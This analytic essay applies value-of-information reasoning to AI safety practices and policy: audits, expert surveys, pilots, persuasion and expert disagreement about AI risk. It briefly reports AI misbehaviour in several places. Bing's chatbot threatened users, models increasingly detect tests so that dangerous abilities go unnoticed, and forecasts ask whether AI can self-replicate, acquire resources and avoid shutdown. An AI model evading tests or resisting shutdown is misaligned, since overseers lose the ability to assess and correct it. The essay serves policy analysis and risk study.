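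Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this model. When Pindyck widens the range of possible harm without changing its average, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting helps only if the news is good, since after bad news society would adopt the policy anyway. This reasoning suits damage that builds up gradually, but it is much less safe for AI, where a disaster during the wait could do harm that no later policy would undo.

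So a decider can't tell from irreversibility alone whether to wait or act now. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, and re-examines this for cases with a tipping point. Option value can also be small compared with ordinary uncertainty about benefits. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than how the analysts valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A developer with little time for analysis should probably improve its estimates of B and c first.

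### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale in the "evidence dilemma" mentioned earlier, which Bengio and colleagues describe without taking a position on particular policies. Acting early could entrench an ineffective policy, which is an unrecoverable loss in terms of the examples above, while waiting could leave society exposed and lose the benefit of protection in the meantime. Which loss is larger depends on the practice, so no single answer to the dilemma will suit every practice.

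Some people want stronger evidence before governments act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several statements of this view and argue against it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants no new kind of regulation until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

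The last of these is the easiest to defend. If "highly committal" means expensive and hard to reverse, option value supports it, as in the example of the audit paid for in advance. But option value gives no reason to delay a cheap rule that a government could repeal. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more fundamental, since it would rule out stating p at all for the most extreme risks. However, a government that does nothing has still made a choice, and it needs some view of the risk to defend it.

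Casper and colleagues reply that demands for evidence have often served to delay regulation. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies that stood to lose from regulation stressed how much remained uncertain. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies choose what to disclose and because there is no record of a new kind of harm until it happens. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

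They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article was later updated with a note that some affiliations were unlisted. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article critically, but they don't refute its argument. The tobacco comparison has a similar limit, because a request for more evidence can be sincere and correct. One way to tell is to ask the person making the request which finding would lead them to support the rule, when they expect to have that finding, and how people will be protected until then.

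Casper and colleagues' own proposal distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

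A small calculation supports the principle. Suppose an audit costs 40 units, brings 100 if it works, and has a 35% chance of working. Over one release, it loses 5 units on average. But if the first audit showed for certain whether auditing works, the developer could buy a second one at the next release only if it would bring a net gain of 60. That knowledge would be worth 0.35 × 60 = 21 units on average, so the first audit would gain 16 units over two releases. The developer would learn less from a real audit, since a clean report may only mean that there was nothing to find, but the audit would still be worth buying if the lesson were worth more than 5 units.

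The proposal is weaker on the downsides of its requirements. Casper and colleagues call the downside of compulsory registration practically negligible, which is plausible for paperwork. They defend more demanding requirements, such as risk assessments, partly by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do them. But those promises don't show that an outside audit is cheap, and the audit would still cause ten days of delay even if it is called process regulation.

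In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a position between waiting and acting now. They count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. For example, they point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, including transparency requirements, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents, but they neither support nor oppose any particular bill.

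Since Bommasani was a lead author of both the 2024 article and the California report, the two sides may be closer than they appear in the exchange. Both want rules that produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence should come before costly restrictions.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that the chance to act may pass, which the timing examples left out. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected computers within a day, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were hard to remove. If there were a 20% chance of losing the opportunity to adopt the first practice during the three-month survey, waiting would yield 7.2 units instead of 9.

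### Review dates, pilots and expiry clauses

Adopting a practice while surveying experts works well only if there are good arrangements for changing course. The decider can set a date to review the practice, or add an expiry clause that ends it unless someone renews it. The choice matters when the people responsible are too busy or too divided to act on the survey, because a practice with only a review date then continues by default.

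| Cost of ignoring the survey after three months | Practice continues | Practice expires |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, c = 80 | 1.5 | 9 |
| p = 0.5, c = 60 | 12.75 | 5.25 |

A review date is therefore safer for a practice that the decider already believes is probably worthwhile, and an expiry clause is safer for one that the decider is trying despite doubts.

Decision-makers can also agree in advance what would make them change course. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers, which automatically tighten controls after certain incidents or when AI gains certain new abilities, and a review every three or six months. Xavier has not tested this framework. In principle, its advantage is that people choose the triggers before they know whom the stricter controls will inconvenience.

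In a pilot, the decider adopts a practice on a small scale to learn about it. Health systems have a similar choice with treatments. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and Longworth, 2011) describes it as balancing the value of evidence about a treatment against the value of access to it. A health system can pay for a treatment while research continues, or pay for it only for patients who take part in a study. Restricting it to a study can be better even when the treatment looks worth its price, if adopting it widely would bring large irrecoverable costs.

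A pilot reveals a practice's drawbacks sooner than its benefits. After three months a developer will know how much of its engineers' time an audit takes, but the absence of a disaster will be almost no evidence that the audit works. If the risk of disaster is 2% a year and a working audit halves it, the chance of three months without a disaster is 99.5% without the audit and 99.75% with it, a likelihood ratio of 1.0025. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, viewed as an experiment, has the same limitation. It can show the drawbacks of waiting two weeks, but not whether researchers would have found something in week six. A pilot should instead count things that happen often enough to measure, such as the faults that auditors find and the developer's own tests miss.

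It also needs something to compare with. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both measure its accuracy at 94%. One introduced the AI in a randomised rollout and records every case in which doctors overrule it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and keeps no such records. Only the first hospital can tell whether the AI improved on what doctors did before. An AI developer could similarly choose at random which of its smaller releases to audit first.

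### How quickly answers go stale

Srivastava and Sah require the evidence behind any decision about an AI system to be current, which they call "temporal validity". This is hard to achieve because AI changes quickly. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Later models can complete much longer tasks. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of the California report in March 2025 and the final version in June. They write that, in those three months, evidence grew that AI could help novices with weapons and that people might lose control of it.

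The effectiveness of a safety practice can change just as fast. Bengio and colleagues find that models have become more likely to detect tests, so testers can more easily miss dangerous abilities before release. An expert who considered such tests reliable in 2024 might reasonably think otherwise today.

To allow for this, the developer can estimate the chance that an answer will no longer be informative when it is needed. For the practice with p = 0.5 and c = 60, a 40% chance of this means an endorsement raises p to 64% instead of 73%, and the panel is worth 2 units instead of 7. If the chance is above 56%, an endorsement can't raise p past the 60% threshold, so the panel is worth nothing.

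Rapid change therefore weakens the case for waiting for a long survey, and for counting its value over many future releases. A panel of ten that answers in two weeks may be more useful than one of 50 that takes three months, especially since the extra 40 people add little when the experts' errors are correlated. The developer could also divide its questions by how quickly the answers are likely to become outdated. It may need to ask at every major release whether auditors can detect deception in the newest models. Whether companies act on unwelcome findings from auditors they pay depends more on incentives than on technology, so a slower, more careful survey on that question could still be useful a few years later.

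## When the deciders disagree

Several deciders may read the same survey, and they can start from very different beliefs. Suppose four developers are considering a practice with B = 100 and c = 20, so each should adopt it if its p is above 20%. They could consult the panel described earlier, which says "works" 80% of the time when a practice works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. (The developers, companies and panels in this section's calculations are invented, as before.)

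| Developer's p | Choice without the panel | p after "works" | p after "doesn't work" | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | don't adopt | 12% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | don't adopt | 23% | 3% | 1 |
| 20% | either | 40% | 7% | 8 |
| 90% | adopt | 96% | 72% | 0 |

If the panel costs 3 units, only the developer with the 20% prior should commission it alone. The developer with the 10% prior should contribute up to 1 unit, and the other two should contribute nothing. An analyst who averaged the four priors would get 31% and value the panel at 4.6 units, but none of the developers holds that prior or values the panel at that amount.

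Better evidence might still be worth getting for the developer with the 5% prior, whose EVPI is 4 units. To change this developer's decision, an endorsement would have to be at least 4.75 times as likely for a practice that works as for one that doesn't. For this panel, the ratio is only 2.7.

### When the company gets little of the benefit

Deciders can also disagree because they stand to gain different amounts. Suppose a company would pay the full 20 units for the practice but receive only 15 of the 100 units of benefit, with the rest going to its users and the public. The company would lose 5 units by adopting the practice even if it were certain to work, so it won't adopt at any p, and evidence of effectiveness has no value for its decision. The threshold for society is still 20%, and at p = 50% society misses an expected net benefit of 30 units if the company refuses.

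The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues suggests that AI developers often face incentives of this kind. Its experts considered AI users and members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. However, the experts also rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, because of liability, reputational damage and regulation.

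Liability or shared costs could make the company's decision depend on the evidence again. The table shows what the panel would be worth to the company at p = 40%.

| Arrangement | Company's benefit | Company's cost | Threshold | EVSI at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 20 | none | 0 |
| Company liable for some of the harm to others | 50 | 20 | 40% | 6 |
| Company liable for all of it | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2 |
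| Others pay 14 units of the cost | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.8 |

Partial liability and cost sharing produce the same threshold here, but the panel is worth less to the company under cost sharing because the company has less to lose from a mistake. Both leave the threshold above society's 20%, so a company with p = 30% would still reject a practice that society should want.

A legal requirement transfers the decision to the regulator, so the panel's value depends on the regulator's prior rather than the companies'. The panel is worth 8 units if that prior is 20% and nothing if it is 90%.

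Evidence about cost can change a company's decision even when evidence about effectiveness can't. If a study found a way to run the same practice for 10 units, the company would adopt it at any p above 67%, even if the law stayed the same.

### Surveys meant to change other people's decisions

A sponsor that has already made up its mind may still want a survey to persuade others, to make experts' agreement public or to give a regulator grounds to act. These can be good reasons, but the sponsor should be able to name the decision the survey would change and estimate how much that change is worth.

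Suppose first that the developer at 90% pays for the panel to persuade the developer at 10%, who would adopt the practice after an endorsement. The sponsor thinks there is a 75% chance of an endorsement and that the practice almost certainly works. Counting everyone's costs and benefits, it expects the survey to bring a gain of 57 units. The developer at 10% expects a gain of 1. An observer at 5% expects a loss of 2.5, because this observer thinks the practice would probably be useless even if the panel endorsed it.

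The sponsor's estimate of 57 units is therefore a poor argument for public funding, because it assumes a belief that others dispute. If the developer the sponsor hopes to persuade has a prior belief of 5% instead of 10%, the survey will persuade nobody, and the gain is zero whoever calculates it.

People can easily be too optimistic about persuading others. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) analyses why, under certain conditions, two people who disagree each expect new information to bring the other closer to their own view. In the example, the sponsor expects the other developer's p to rise from 10% to 18% on average, while that developer expects it to stay at 10%.

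The same theory gives a reason to be wary of some sponsors. A sponsor who only wants the practice adopted may prefer a less informative study if the audience already views the practice more favourably than the sponsor does, because a more informative one could lower the audience's opinion. The incentives are better when the two sides want the same outcome and differ only in their beliefs. *Slow persuasion* (2019) proves that a sufficiently patient sponsor will then provide full information, as long as information is valuable. So it helps to know whether the sponsor would gain from adoption even if the practice were useless.

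Making agreement public can change decisions without changing anyone's view of the practice. Suppose every company is certain that a practice works and would gain 15 units from it, before costs. Adopting it costs a company 10 units if its rivals adopt it too, but 20 if they don't, because some customers leave. Each company should adopt the practice if it thinks its rivals are more than 50% likely to do the same. If a published survey raised a company's estimate of that chance from 40% to 70%, its expected result from adopting would go from a loss of 1 unit to a gain of 2.

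A survey meant to change companies' expectations of one another should ask what each would do if the others adopted the practice. The 2023 survey already made experts' support for outside audits public, so repeating it would change those expectations only if companies had missed or doubted the first result. A joint commitment would change them more directly.

American rule-making provides evidence on the third reason, giving a regulator grounds to act. Federal agencies generally must invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build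 a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

A survey could therefore help a regulator by making a rule more likely to survive a legal challenge, even if it changed neither the rule nor the regulator's mind. Suppose a rule has an expected net benefit of 30 units if it survives, and a 60% chance of surviving. A survey that raised that chance to 65% would be worth 1.5 units. This assumes the rule is good, since a survey could also help a bad rule survive.

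The kind of evidence seems to matter more than the number of people behind it. Tran and colleagues cite research in which mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. They also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. So an estimate of how many faults auditors find may be more useful to a regulator than another count of experts who approve of audits.

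### Choosing the experts or questions to get an answer

A sponsor who wants to persuade people has a reason to pick experts who will agree, or to ask a question that is hard to say no to. Suppose a hand-picked panel endorses 95% of working practices and 85% of useless ones, but a developer at p = 10% assumes the panel is the usual one. The developer will adopt the practice if the panel endorses it. On average, it expects to gain 1 unit from consulting the panel but will lose 7.7.

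A sponsor can also mislead with honest panels by hiding some of the results. If it commissions three independent panels and publishes only a favourable answer, it will have one to publish 99% of the time when the practice works and 66% of the time when it doesn't. This lowers the likelihood ratio of a published favourable answer from 2.7 to 1.5. A developer who initially gave the practice a 10% chance of working, and who knew about the other panels, would raise that only to 14%, which is too low to adopt the practice.

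Readers can learn something from a sponsor's choice of study as well as from its result. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) models a sponsor who has some private information before choosing a public experiment. The paper finds that when experiments are costly, well-informed sponsors don't necessarily choose more revealing ones. A company that knows its auditors rarely find anything might prefer to ask experts whether audits are a good idea in principle.

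Tran and colleagues looked for similar problems in 2,664 comments on proposed American AI policies. They distinguish "issue advocates", who offer evidence for one policy, from "honest brokers", who set out a wider range of options. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. But every type of commenter cited its own work, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations. The study can't show what influenced regulators, because it measured only what they received.

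People can use even an honest survey to support claims that go beyond its results. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest AI companies need to improve their risk management. A reviewer in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* replied that one may agree, but that it is hard to see how this follows from the results. The survey asked what companies should do and did not measure what they were already doing.

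A sponsor can make a survey more credible by publishing the invitation list and the question wording before anyone answers, and by promising to publish the results whatever they are. The sponsor can also let critics of the practice choose half of the experts and approve the questions.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one they ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, where an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

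The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

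Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response to AI as the reason.

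The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom the question had the median effect.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
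| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. They calculated that learning the result would narrow the gap by about 1 point on average, to 21.5 points. (Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7.) The gap would narrow only if testers found nothing and the concerned participant became less worried. If testers found the abilities, the gap would widen.

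Even that 1 point depends on whose forecast one uses. The average gap stays at 22.7 points under the concerned participant's probability of 31.5%, but shrinks to 20.9 under the sceptic's 15%. The sceptic expects events to move the concerned participant towards the sceptic's view, while the concerned participant, whose beliefs are consistent, expects no change on average.

Another question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. It would have widened the gap by about 10% for its median pair. If the researchers did halve their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Each group would update most if people like its own members changed their minds. A developer who wants to convince sceptics should therefore not rely on a panel of safety specialists,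 however large.

The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Hypothetical forecasts may also be a poor guide to how people will really update. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if AI were to kill growing numbers of people in two separate incidents was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. The study was also about the distant future. Whether auditors find planted faults is a much narrower question, and a trial could reduce disagreement about it more than any of the study's questions did.

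### Why AI experts disagree

Experts may disagree because the less worried ones haven't heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation.

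The link could run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The adversarial collaboration also counts against ignorance as the main explanation, because its participants still disagreed even though they could summarise the other side's best arguments well.

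They differed more over how to reason about the future. Sceptics gave weight to how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants thought past experience was a poor guide to AI more intelligent than people, because such AI would be so new. The two groups were much closer over a longer period. Sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and concerned participants 40%, for the chance that AI will cause some severe harm, such as halving the population, in the next thousand years.

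Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each argument into its premises and find where opposing arguments first part ways. For existential risk, the sources of disagreement were:

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
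| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Nearly half of the disagreements about jobs were over forecasts, while values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI companions. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and people may not state their real reasons in public. But the result agrees with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that the two sides had different expectations about how AI will develop.

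This matters for surveys because, as Koçak and colleagues point out, research can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, while disagreements about values call for negotiation. In their own results, Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about who is exposed to AI risks mostly factual, and disagreement about who is responsible for reducing them mostly a matter of values. A survey could help two regulators agree on whether audits work but leave them disagreeing about who should pay.

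Past accuracy doesn't settle whose prior to use, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

### Deciding without a shared prior

When the parties can't agree on a prior, an analyst can calculate the value of a survey for each of them, as in the table of four developers. If they have to decide together, the value also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the five members of a standards committee put p at 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% and 90%, and each votes for the practice if p is above 20%. Under majority rule, the practice fails by three votes to two. An endorsement from the panel would raise the member at 10% to 23% and the member at 15% to 32%, so the practice would pass by four to one.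 If the committee required unanimity, the member at 5% would still block the practice after an endorsement, so the survey wouldn't change the decision.

A second approach is to look for practices that everyone would adopt. All four developers in the first table should adopt a practice with B = 100 and c = 2, because its threshold is 2%. Even the large disagreement between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration may not affect such a decision. In the earlier example, a $40 million audit removes one-thousandth of the risk of extinction if it works. The threshold is about 0.006% at the concerned group's final estimate of the risk, 20%, and about 1% at the sceptics' estimate, 0.12%. Anyone who thinks the audit has at least a 2% chance of working should buy it on either estimate, unless the money would do more good elsewhere.

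People with opposing forecasts have already found common ground of this kind. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-authors make shared recommendations that include transparency from developers and independent auditing, although some of them expect a radical break in history and others expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. Similarly, *AI preparedness*, from the think tank CFG, lists 20 policy options for Europe that each perform well in all five of its scenarios, which range from market consolidation to an arms race between the United States and China.

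The drawback is that the practices everyone accepts are often cheap or loosely defined. Expensive practices, where a wrong decision does the most damage, are the least likely to be among them.

When the parties disagree about the prior, the analyst can leave it open and find the value at which the decision flips. With B = 100 and c = 20, the parties don't have to agree whether p is 30% or 90%, because both are above 20%. They need to argue only if some of them put p above 20% and others put it below. The panel described earlier can change a party's choice only if that party's p is between about 9% and 47%, so the parties can also see quickly whether a survey could settle the argument.

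The same method works when people disagree about the danger instead of the practice. In the earlier example, a working audit halved the risk of a disaster costing 10,000 units. If everyone accepts those figures and agrees that the audit costs 20 units and has a 50% chance of working, the audit is worth adopting when the baseline risk is above 0.8%. One party may put the risk at 2% and another at 20%, and they can still agree to adopt the audit. If a third party puts it at 0.5%, the group should ask its experts whether the risk is above or below 0.8%, which is much easier to answer than how large it is.
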